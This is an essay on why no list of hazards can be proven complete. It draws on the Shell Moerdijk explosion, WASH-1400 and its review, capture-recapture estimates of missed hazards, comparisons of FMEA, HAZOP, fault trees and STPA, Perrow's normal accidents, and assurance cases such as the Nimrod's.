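# Why hazard identification can never be proven complete, in engineering and in AI

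## Why can no list of hazards be proven complete?

Hazard identification is the step in safety engineering in which analysts list the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers who work on chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft or weapons draw up this list first, then estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, and then change the design or the operating rules to deal with the worst ones. Developers of AI systems have adopted parts of this practice. Nobody has found a way to show that such a list is complete. The reasons are partly logical and partly practical, and engineers have argued about them since at least the 1970s.

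A *loss* is harm that the people responsible for a system want to prevent, such as death, injury or major damage. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable conditions around it, leads to a loss. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the words roughly this way in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. For example, a runaway reaction in a chemical reactor is a hazard, and if it burns a worker standing nearby, the burns are a loss. Engineers can control the state of the reactor but have much less control over who is near it.

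Every later step in safety work relies on the list of hazards. Analysts assign probabilities to the listed hazards, test engineers write tests for them, and designers size relief valves to handle them. A hazard missing from the list gets none of this treatment. The final risk figure does not reveal the omission, because an unlisted hazard adds nothing to it, just like a hazard that cannot happen.

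### The completeness question

In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked whether analysts have thought of everything and, if so, how they know. He called this pair the completeness question. He held that analysts cannot answer it with common methods of hazard analysis such as HAZOP (a team applies guide words to a design) and FMEA (analysts list how each part can fail). Finishing either procedure does not show that the team has found every hazard.

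Ladkin's remedy comes from formal specification in software. Analysts choose a representation of the system and list every object, property and relation in it, which gives them a logical language. They then work out the causes of each accident or hazard they can express in this language and devise countermeasures. To keep the job manageable, they begin with a description so simple that its correctness is close to obvious, add detail in small steps, and prove at each step that the new description is a faithful refinement of the last. Any doubt about completeness then concerns only the first description. Ladkin's group had already used this kind of refinement on a mobile-phone protocol, moving from a simple first-in, first-out queue to the full algorithm through about a hundred pages of proofs.

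In a simplified example, a team describes a vessel by its pressure, temperature and liquid level, each of which can be low, normal or high. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The team can examine all 27, mark the dangerous ones and prove that it skipped none. Its list then has *relative completeness*: it covers every hazard the team can express in that description. *Absolute completeness* would mean that the list covers every hazard the real vessel has. If the liquid is slowly corroding a weld, rechecking the 27 states won't reveal that hazard, because the description doesn't include welds. The team can add the weld, but the larger description may also leave something out.

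To call a hazard list complete is to claim that no hazard exists outside it. One counterexample refutes this universal negative, but a search that finds nothing proves it only if the searchers know they have looked everywhere. They can know that only within a description of the system, because only a description limits what there is to search. The analysts may also believe something false, in which case even flawless reasoning from their description gives a wrong list. And the plant, its materials and the habits of the people who run it keep changing after the analysis ends.

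### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, were restarting a unit after a routine change of catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction inside. To wet and warm the pellets, they circulated ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, through two reactors. At about 22:48 one of the reactors exploded, and a separation vessel exploded about twenty seconds later. Debris landed 800 metres away, and two people working nearby suffered burns and bruises. The Dutch Safety Board found in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) that the ethylbenzene had reacted with the catalyst, which Shell had believed could not happen.

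Shell's belief that ethylbenzene was inert towards the catalyst went back to a laboratory test in 1977, when the company heated the liquid to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and detected no reaction. Shell then treated ethylbenzene as inert under all process conditions, although the test had not established this. When Shell reviewed the design of the Moerdijk unit in 1997, the reviewers studied what might go wrong during production and while the catalyst was being conditioned with hydrogen, but ignored the heating phase because they did not regard it as risky. As a result, the designers provided no automatic control for heating and no pressure relief that could cope with a runaway reaction, and the operators' instructions omitted the heating rate of 30°C an hour specified in the design data. On the night of the accident, the operators settled on 50°C an hour.

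In 2010 and 2011 Shell carried out a study at Moerdijk to find unwanted chemical reactions, but did not consider whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst, despite evidence that it could. The safety data sheet for ethylbenzene warned of violent reactions with oxidising agents, and the technical literature described reactions between many hydrocarbons and chromium(VI) oxide, which the catalyst contained. In April 2010 a sister plant in Nanhai, China, had a runaway during the same heating step. Temperatures there passed 685°C, while the Moerdijk reactors had a design temperature of 210°C. The Nanhai operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not look into the operators' suspicion.

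Meanwhile the system had changed since Shell tested it in 1977. The original reactor was full of liquid. In the newer design the liquid trickles down over the pellets, so dry spots can form and overheat. Shell also adopted a different catalyst, and in 2011 the manufacturer changed how it made that catalyst. The proportion of chromium(VI) compounds in it rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent by weight to as much as 5 per cent. The new figure was in the data sheet, but the manufacturer did not point it out because it fell within the agreed specification. When Shell screened the catalyst for risk in 2014, the screeners assumed that its properties had not changed.

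Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst. One automatic device, built to control a hazard the engineers had identified, worked as designed but worsened a hazard they had not identified. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, the device closed the line to the flare, the burner that disposes of excess gas, to keep liquid out of it. Closing the line also trapped the gas that the unforeseen reaction was producing. The line had closed earlier that evening and reopened, and the investigators could not say why it stayed closed the second time.

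The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid held that Shell could have foreseen the reaction with a basic test at the time of the changes, and that Shell broke its own rules by not reassessing the risks. These criticisms are fair, but the accident also reflects a limit of hazard identification. In hindsight, a single test would seem enough to reveal almost any missed hazard. A chemical plant relies on a great many beliefs that one substance does not react with another, and engineers use their other beliefs to choose which ones to test. Marion den Hollander, a Shell safety engineer, later told a meeting of Dutch engineers how Shell had made that choice. According to KIVI's *Boom what happened*, a notice from the Dutch engineering society, the reaction was missing from the experimental programme because Shell considered the liquid inert. One of the lessons was to let outsiders help review such programmes.

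### How much does a formal description help?

Ladkin's method might have caught the reaction. If the analysts at Moerdijk had included "reacts with" among their relations, "ethylbenzene reacts with the catalyst" would have been a sentence of L, and a team going through L mechanically would have had to consider it. The team might still have dismissed the hazard because of the 1977 test, but it would have done so in writing, and a later reader could have asked which catalyst was tested and at what temperature.

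In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) found it very odd that people call completeness impossible, given how much time hazard analysis teams spend discussing it. Ladkin advised setting an objective criterion of relative completeness, showing that the list meets it, and then asking what phenomena the criterion leaves out. Ladkin also described how the computer scientist Daniel Jackson had used formal analysis to show that an example in one of Leveson's books was not a complete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had missed. This is some evidence for the method, but it also shows that any claim of completeness is provisional, since it took a further analysis to expose each gap.

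Drew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, argued in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (2016) that advocates of formal methods overlook a basic trade-off. The more effort analysts put into making a model of the world analysable, the less it resembles the world, and the greater the chance that the safety problems lie outside the analysis. Rae did not think this insurmountable, but wanted evidence that a company using the technique ends up with a better system. Rae would not accept trials in which the technique's inventors choose the people, choose the problem and interpret the results.

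Ladkin had pointed to software, where firms now routinely deliver critical programs that are demonstrably free of run-time errors, which nobody could do thirty years earlier. The analogy is weak because no language defines what counts as a hazard of a chemical plant. A programming language does define what counts as a run-time error, so relative completeness is enough for that purpose.

Ladkin and Rae hardly differ on the logic, because Ladkin's last step concedes that the criterion will leave things out. They disagree about whether the formal work helps people take that step or distracts them from it, and neither produced measurements. Rae's trade-off is a good warning but probably too strong as a law. The reaction at Moerdijk, for example, was overlooked because of an informal assumption, not an overly formal model.

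### What counts as complete enough?

American nuclear regulators had faced the same question forty years earlier. The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, known as WASH-1400, estimated the risk of accidents at US nuclear power plants. It used event trees, which branch forward from an initial mishap, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its causes. It put the chance of a core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000.

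The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) gives an argument for completeness that rests on more than a promise to search carefully. Nearly all the radioactivity stays inside the fuel pellets unless the fuel melts, and fuel melts only if it generates more heat than the plant removes. In the reactor core, that can happen only if the cooling water escapes through a rupture or the power rises beyond what the cooling systems can handle. The top of the tree is therefore complete because of physics, and does not depend on analysts imagining every possibility.

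Further down, the team did have to rely on it. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama is an example. Large electrical fires can disable enough equipment to cause either kind of imbalance, so the scheme already had a place for them, but the 1974 draft report had considered them only qualitatively. After the fire, the team added a figure for Browns Ferry, about 1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. This was a fifth of the overall estimate, and the team judged that it was not a major contribution.

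The Commission then asked an outside group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, declared it "conceptually impossible" to be complete in a mathematical sense when constructing event trees and fault trees. They asked instead whether analysts could demonstrate with reasonable assurance that they had omitted only small contributions. The group defined a significant contribution as a factor of two or more in overall risk, so an omitted accident sequence is significant if it adds at least as much risk as all the listed sequences together. This threshold is lenient, because several omissions could each fall below it and still add up to a large error.

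The group was "of mixed minds" on whether the method could, in practice, give estimates complete and certain enough to be useful for something as complex as a reactor. There was some ground for optimism, because in the three years since the study's publication nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also produced no recognised forerunner of an unlisted major accident, except possibly Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might raise the estimate by a small factor at most, and not tenfold. Some had a nagging feeling that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that the total probability of all sequences, known and unknown, is well below the limit set by experience.

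Simple arithmetic supports von Hippel. Several hundred reactor-years without a core melt are evidence against a rate of one in a hundred per reactor-year, but they are too few to distinguish one in a thousand from one in 20,000. Unlisted accident sequences could account for the entire difference. Lewis and colleagues delivered their report in September 1978, six months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

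### Can anyone measure what is missing?

The reasonable-assurance test requires some idea of how many hazards the list is missing. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch some, tag them, release them, and later make a second catch. The share of tagged animals in the second catch indicates what share of the whole population they tagged.

Two teams that analyse the same system can do likewise. Let the first team list N₁ hazards and the second N₂, with N₁₂ on both lists. The first team found N₁₂ of the second team's N₂ hazards, a share of N₁₂ / N₂. If the second list is a fair sample of all N hazards, the first team found the same share of the whole, so N₁ / N = N₁₂ / N₂. Rearranged, this is the capture-recapture formula:

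N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, a 2006 British study by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, compared the hazard logs kept by two contractors on a Ministry of Defence project. The contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. An independent safety auditor matched the logs entry by entry halfway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first results, repeated the matching at the end.

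| | Mid-point, with optional enhancements | Mid-point, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |

At the mid-point the estimate was 46 × 40 / 22 = 83.6 hazards. The contractors had identified 64 different hazards between them, which suggests that about twenty were on neither list. By the end the estimate was 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9 against 46 found, so roughly one was missing. Part of this improvement is an artefact, because the first figure includes enhancements that the customer later abandoned. Without them the mid-point estimate is 67.5.

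The exercise took little effort and was useful as a practical check. One contractor had listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. The Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. But the exercise cannot prove that a list is complete. Matching entries takes judgement. One log had "human error" where the other had a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, and the estimated total depends on whether the auditor counts one match or three. The two firms were also designing different equipment, so a hazard peculiar to one design could not appear in the other firm's log. This lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

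The formula can also underestimate the total, which is a more serious error. It assumes that the teams are independent, so that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But some hazards are easier to spot, and both teams will spot them. Caseley and colleagues give the example of a first list with 30 hazards and a second with 20, all of which are also on the first. The formula gives a total of 30, which would mean the first team missed nothing. That may be right, but if the second team was cursory and picked up only the obvious hazards, the true total could be well above 30.

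The two contractors were far from independent in this sense. They worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, both used HAZOP with checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on the related tasks. Caseley and colleagues treat these similarities as grounds for confidence in the comparison, which is reasonable for comparing the two firms. But the similarities are a problem for estimating what both firms overlooked, because people with the same documents and methods tend to overlook the same things.

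If the equipment had ten more hazards, or a hundred, that both contractors were unable to see for the same reason, their lists would still have 40 and 41 entries with 35 in common, and the estimate would still be 46.9. Similarly, if two separate teams at Moerdijk in 2011 had both been convinced that ethylbenzene was inert, they would both have left the reaction off their lists, and the overlap between the lists would not have revealed the omission.

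## What do HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA find, and what do they miss?

Teams that use the same method tend to overlook the same hazards, so it matters what each method leads people to look for. FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees are at least fifty years old and still standard in industry. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is newer, and Leveson designed it to find hazards she thinks the other three miss.

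A small machine shows how these methods differ. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a textbook for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, describes a pump that fills a pressure tank. An operator starts it by briefly pressing a button, S1. This closes K1, a relay (a switch operated by an electric current). K1 then holds itself closed and powers a second relay, K2, which turns on the pump. After 60 seconds the tank reaches its intended pressure, and a pressure switch, S, opens and cuts the current to K2, which stops the pump. If S sticks closed, a timer relay, R, opens after 60 seconds and shuts the system down. The tank has a drain valve but no relief valve to let out excess pressure. The hazard is a pressure higher than the tank can bear, and the loss would be an injury to someone nearby when it bursts.

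### FMEA starts from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis, analysts take the parts one at a time, list the ways each can fail, and trace the effect on the whole system. For the tank, a few of the lines might be:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relay K2 | Contacts stick closed | Pump cannot stop; tank bursts |
| Relay K2 | Contacts fail to close | Pump does not start; no danger |
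| Pressure switch S | Contacts stick closed | Timer stops the pump; no burst |
| Timer relay R | Contacts fail to open | None while S works |

The first line is a real finding, because the timer does not protect against a stuck K2. The failures in the last two lines each look harmless alone, but the tank bursts if S and R fail together. Analysts can also examine pairs of failures, but 1,000 failure modes make 499,500 pairs. Vesely and colleagues call exhaustiveness "a luxury that we cannot afford".

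An FMEA lists the ways each part in a design can fail, so it has no entry for a part the designers left out, such as a relief valve.

### HAZOP starts from the design intent

In a hazard and operability study, a team starts with what each part of the process should do. It combines guide words with parameters such as flow and pressure to identify possible deviations, then looks for the causes and consequences of each.

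| Guide word | Parameter | Deviation | Possible cause and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Flow | Nothing enters the tank | Blocked pipe; pump overheats |
| More | Pressure | Pressure passes the threshold | Pump does not stop; tank bursts |
| More | Temperature | Fluid gets too hot | Nearby fire; pressure rises with the pump off |

The temperature line describes a danger that needs no faulty part. It also prompts the team to ask how the pressure would escape, and so to notice the missing relief valve. But the team measures every deviation against the design intent, which may itself be wrong. If the designers chose a threshold too high for the tank, the pump can work exactly as designed and still burst the tank. The team also has to choose which parameters to examine, and if it never considers the fluid's composition, it is unlikely to ask whether the fluid corrodes the tank.

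### Fault trees start from one unwanted event

To build a fault tree, analysts choose an unwanted "top event", ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause. They join the answers with OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all are necessary. Vesely and colleagues take as their top event a rupture of the tank after pumping starts. If each letter stands for the failure of that part, with T for the tank itself, their simplified tree amounts to:

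Rupture = T or K2 or (S and (S1 or K1 or R))

Multiplying out the brackets gives five *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event: {T}, {K2}, {S, S1}, {S, K1} and {S, R}. The tree therefore includes the pair of failures that a part-by-part FMEA would miss.

The handbook assumes a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for K2 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tank. The three pairs together add less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the total is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and K2 accounts for 86 per cent of it. Students who practised on this example often went straight from the rupture to the pressure switch and missed K2 completely.

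The tree leaves out wiring, pipes and most failures that parts suffer in conditions they were not built for. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds most credible. These omissions matter more as the calculated risk falls. Suppose the designers add a second relay, so that both would have to stick. If the two fail independently, the calculated probability drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A wiring fault with a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ would then be twice as likely to burst the tank as all the failures in the tree combined.

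A fault tree also covers only the causes of its chosen top event. A tree for rupture does not include a worker being scalded by fluid from the drain, and analysts can only draw trees for events they have already thought of.

### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that the older methods share an outdated event-chain model of accidents, in which one failure leads to the next until someone is hurt. In an example from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), moisture in a tank corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and fragments injure people. Engineers who think this way try to prevent the failures or put barriers between them.

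When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the leg sensors produced a brief signal, as the engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and software both met their specifications, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore the signal in flight. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) attributes the omission to a safety assessment that relied on fault trees and a variant of FMEA.

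Management decisions are another gap. Leveson writes that before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the company had postponed maintenance, leaving alarms out of order, and had placed trailers too close to a dangerous unit. Its own audits had identified serious risks, but managers did not act on them. An FMEA would list the alarms, but not the decision to postpone their repair.

The critique is strong but somewhat overstated. Vesely and colleagues allow human errors and "any other pertinent events" in a fault tree, and engineers have adapted both FMEA and HAZOP to software. An analyst who thought of the lander's false signal could have included it in a fault tree, but the older methods lack a step that prompts the analyst to think of it. HAZOP is a partial exception, as Leveson acknowledges, because it looks for deviations as well as failures.

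Ladkin (2014), who does not advocate STPA, also supports the critique in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. He cites a Boeing 777 that pitched without command after leaving Perth in 2005. The usual techniques had not identified the software error responsible, and Ladkin held that they never could have. He favoured gradually improving the old methods over learning what he called "an entire sociological-system model".

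### STPA starts from control

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Its four steps would go roughly as follows for the tank.

First, the analysts name the losses and hazards. Here the loss is injury, and the hazard is a pressure higher than the tank can bear.

Second, they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The operator commands the relay circuit, the circuit commands the pump, and the pressure switch sends information back to the circuit. The handbook mentions no gauge, so the operator gets no information about how full the tank is. The diagram can also include the managers who choose the equipment and write the instructions.

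Third, they look for *unsafe control actions*, which are of four types:

| Type | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Missing | The circuit does not stop the pump at the threshold pressure |
| Wrongly given | The operator restarts the pump when the tank is full |
| Badly timed | The circuit stops the pump after the pressure has passed the safe limit |
| Wrong duration | The operator holds the start button down for more than 60 seconds |

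Fourth, they work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The operator's two actions are harmless while the pressure switch works. But suppose the switch has stuck and the timer has just stopped the pump. The operator has no gauge, assumes the tank is not yet full, and presses the button again, this time holding it down. Current through the button bypasses the timer, and the tank bursts. The handbook's full tree includes a force that stays on the button, but Vesely and colleagues did not look for its causes and dropped it from the simplified tree.

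Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes by where control breaks down. In the first, the controller has correct information but still acts unsafely, for instance because somebody set the threshold for a stronger tank. In the second, the information is wrong, as when S sticks. In the third, the command does not take effect, as when K2 sticks. In the fourth, the process behaves dangerously whatever the command, as when a fire heats the full tank. Vesely and colleagues also considered an unsuitable tank, but chose not to trace that fault further. An STPA team would go on to ask who orders replacement tanks and whether anyone tells them the threshold.

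The four classes let analysts check for gaps, but only by class. Analysts still have to think of the causes within each class. Thomas lists common causes, but his lists are open-ended and finish with "Etc.", and his simplest advice for finding causes is to ask people who know the system.

STPA also takes the control structure as given, and analysts draw that structure from what they believe about the system. If a team were convinced, as the engineers at Moerdijk were, that two substances could not react, it would have little reason to include control of that reaction in the structure.

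### What do the comparisons show?

The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, claims that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with the older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found, and many more, at much lower cost.

The best evidence for STPA is probably a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes. A qualified team did a HAZOP on the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertilizer plant before the plant opened, and produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". The team did not identify the need to shut a seal gas valve when a unit called the methanator tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team then applied STPA using only documents from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. With less than half as many people and less than half the time,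 it identified the causes of the accident and the corrections that the plant later made.

The result is impressive, but the design favoured STPA. The researchers used a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that point. A fair test would count how many of the HAZOP's 436 actions the STPA team missed, which Leveson's account does not report, and would also include plants where the HAZOP had gone well.

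In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used all three methods, a different one on each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task.

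| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement listed | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA scored highest on both counts of requirements but took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that someone finds. But the three figures add up to 100 per cent, so either no two groups listed the same requirement for a system, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The row is best read as each method's share of the combined output, so requirements that every group missed do not affect it.

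*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) gives weaker support to the handbook's claim. One author applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system, and another later applied FMEA to it. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards. The lists differed a good deal, although Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the results were similar. Eight hazards appeared only in the FMEA, including a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device. Only the STPA included unnecessary braking after a false collision signal.

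The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Thirteen of the FMEA entries match something in the STPA, which gives an estimate of 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards in total. But two STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries, so only 11 STPA entries have a match, and using 11 raises the estimate to 42. Between six and twelve hazards may therefore be on neither list.

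Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had twenty years' experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five in research. Leveson raises a similar objection to the literature in general. She writes that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, and that in those studies the HAZOP teams are usually expert, the STPA teams often are not, and the systems are often very simple. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a 2014 review for the Finnish nuclear industry, Teikari found early experience with STPA very positive but wanted more of it to come from independent users.

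Leveson's warning is reasonable, but it also applies to favourable studies and fits badly with the handbook's confidence. If STPA's defenders blame the analyst whenever an STPA misses a hazard, no study could count against the method. The eight hazards in Sulaman's study show that an STPA can miss hazards an FMEA would find. The evidence supports the weaker claim that STPA often finds hazards in software and human control that the older methods miss, and that engineers would do well to use it alongside them.

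These studies all compare methods with each other. The Finnish researcher Suokas also compared HAZOP's findings with accident reports. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP identified 89 per cent of the hazards found in his experiment, counting only hazards of the kind it looks for (its *coverage*), and 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports (its *validity*). So HAZOP missed 29 per cent of the hazards that had already contributed to accidents, and this figure leaves out hazards that had not yet caused one. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

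### The fault tree that kept growing

The STPA published as an example in Leveson's book was also incomplete. Jackson, and then Sanders, found gaps in it.

The handbook's pressure tank has a similar history. The system has half a dozen main parts, yet specialists were still adding to its fault tree nineteen years after the handbook came out. Leveson reworked the tree in a 1995 book, and Kamen and Hassenzahl reworked it again in 1999. In 2000 Ladkin's group analysed the tank's control loops and turned the result into a tree, which Ladkin considered obviously more complete than any of the others.

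Ladkin acknowledged the usual reply to such exercises, that any doctoral student can improve a technique on a chosen example, but he thought so many improvements were good evidence that the standard methods miss things. By 2014 he had not seen anyone improve on his group's tree. He joked that perhaps people had grown bored with the game, he had missed the paper, or the tree was perfect. A better method had made the tree longer, but he could not tell from it which explanation was true.

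## Can a system be accepted as safe when some of its hazards may be unknown?

Someone has to decide whether a plant may start up or an aircraft may fly, even though its list of hazards can't be proven complete. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies should not be allowed to operate. He considered accidents inevitable in any system that combines *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*.

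### Perrow's normal accidents

A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line is simpler, because a fault in the middle is unlikely to interact with a fault near the end. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and substitutes are scarce, so one failure quickly causes others.

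Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher falls ill, someone else can take the class. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it might fail, even if they cannot always prevent the failure. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and the damage spreads before the operators have worked out what is happening. Perrow calls this a normal accident because it comes from the structure of the system, however rarely it happens.

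Perrow's leading case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying water to carry heat away from the reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves in their pipes were closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Pockets of steam then formed in the reactor system and pushed up the water level in the one tank the operators were watching. They concluded that the system had too much water, so they followed their training and cut back the emergency supply, and more than half the core melted.

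Perrow counts four failures: the main pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and the indicator light. According to *Accidents, Normal*, three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled each one alone. Analysts could have listed all four without considering them together. A system with 1,000 failure modes has about 41 billion possible combinations of four failures.

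Perrow concluded that when such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He included nuclear weapons and nuclear power among the systems to abandon.

### Are such accidents really inevitable?

Researchers led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low number of accidents to training, learning from experience, and safety goals at every level of the organisation. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared their theory with Perrow's, using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found that Perrow's explained them better. Training there was often ineffective, and rival groups had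 reasons not to learn from accidents.

Perrow accepts that normal accidents may be very rare, so a good safety record cannot settle this dispute. His theory is therefore hard to test.

Leveson objects that many of the accidents Perrow cites were preventable, and the history of Three Mile Island supports this. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water too soon. An engineer at the manufacturer urged clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 had also drawn attention to small leaks and human error. Preventing the accident did not require a search through 41 billion combinations. *Accidents, Normal* itself concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were all avoidable and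 not normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

Leveson's objection weakens Perrow's examples more than his conclusion. Even if engineers could have prevented each past accident, they might still be unable to prevent every future one.

The sociologist John Downer gave a different reason for expecting accidents in *737-Cabriolet* (2011). Engineers' tests and models rest on theories, and some of those theories will be wrong. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a growing crack would open a small flap in the skin and let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny fatigue cracks joined up and the roof tore away. Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that happens because a belief engineers had good reason to hold turns out to be false.

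An epistemic accident can happen in a simple, loosely coupled system, and a more thorough search for combinations of failures would not reveal it. Moerdijk was similar, though Shell had more warning that its belief was wrong. Downer expects more of these accidents in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. Engineers also have less time to gain that experience than they once did. Leveson (2011) estimates in *Engineering a Safer World* that a basic discovery once took thirty years to become a commercial product and now takes two or three.

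### Arguing that a system is safe

Most industries have not followed Perrow's advice. In many of them, a developer who wants approval for a dangerous system writes an *assurance case*, also called a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, discusses a small example about an imaginary control system with three hazards. Leaving out a separate branch on software, it amounts to this:

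| | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard H1 cannot occur | Mathematical proof about the design |
| 2 | H2 has a probability below one in a million per year | Fault tree |
| 3 | H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year | Fault tree |
| 4 | H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards | Description of the hazard analysis |
| | Therefore the system is acceptably safe | |

Without statement 4, the case shows only that the developers have controlled the hazards they found. This premise is easy to overlook because the main claim in the original diagram is that "all identified hazards" have been dealt with, while the assumption that the developers have identified every hazard is in a small note at the side. Rushby finds another gap in the argument, which treats the hazards as independent and doesn't cover what happens if two occur together.

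The evidence for statement 4 is also the weakest. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that developers might support such a statement by showing that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This is probably the best evidence available, but it doesn't show which hazards they missed. HAZOP is a well-accepted method, yet in Suokas's comparison it missed 29 per cent of the hazards in accident reports.

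### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that had overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

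The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The developers had listed the fire hazard, as H73. In the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave describes how they dealt with it. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including H73, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

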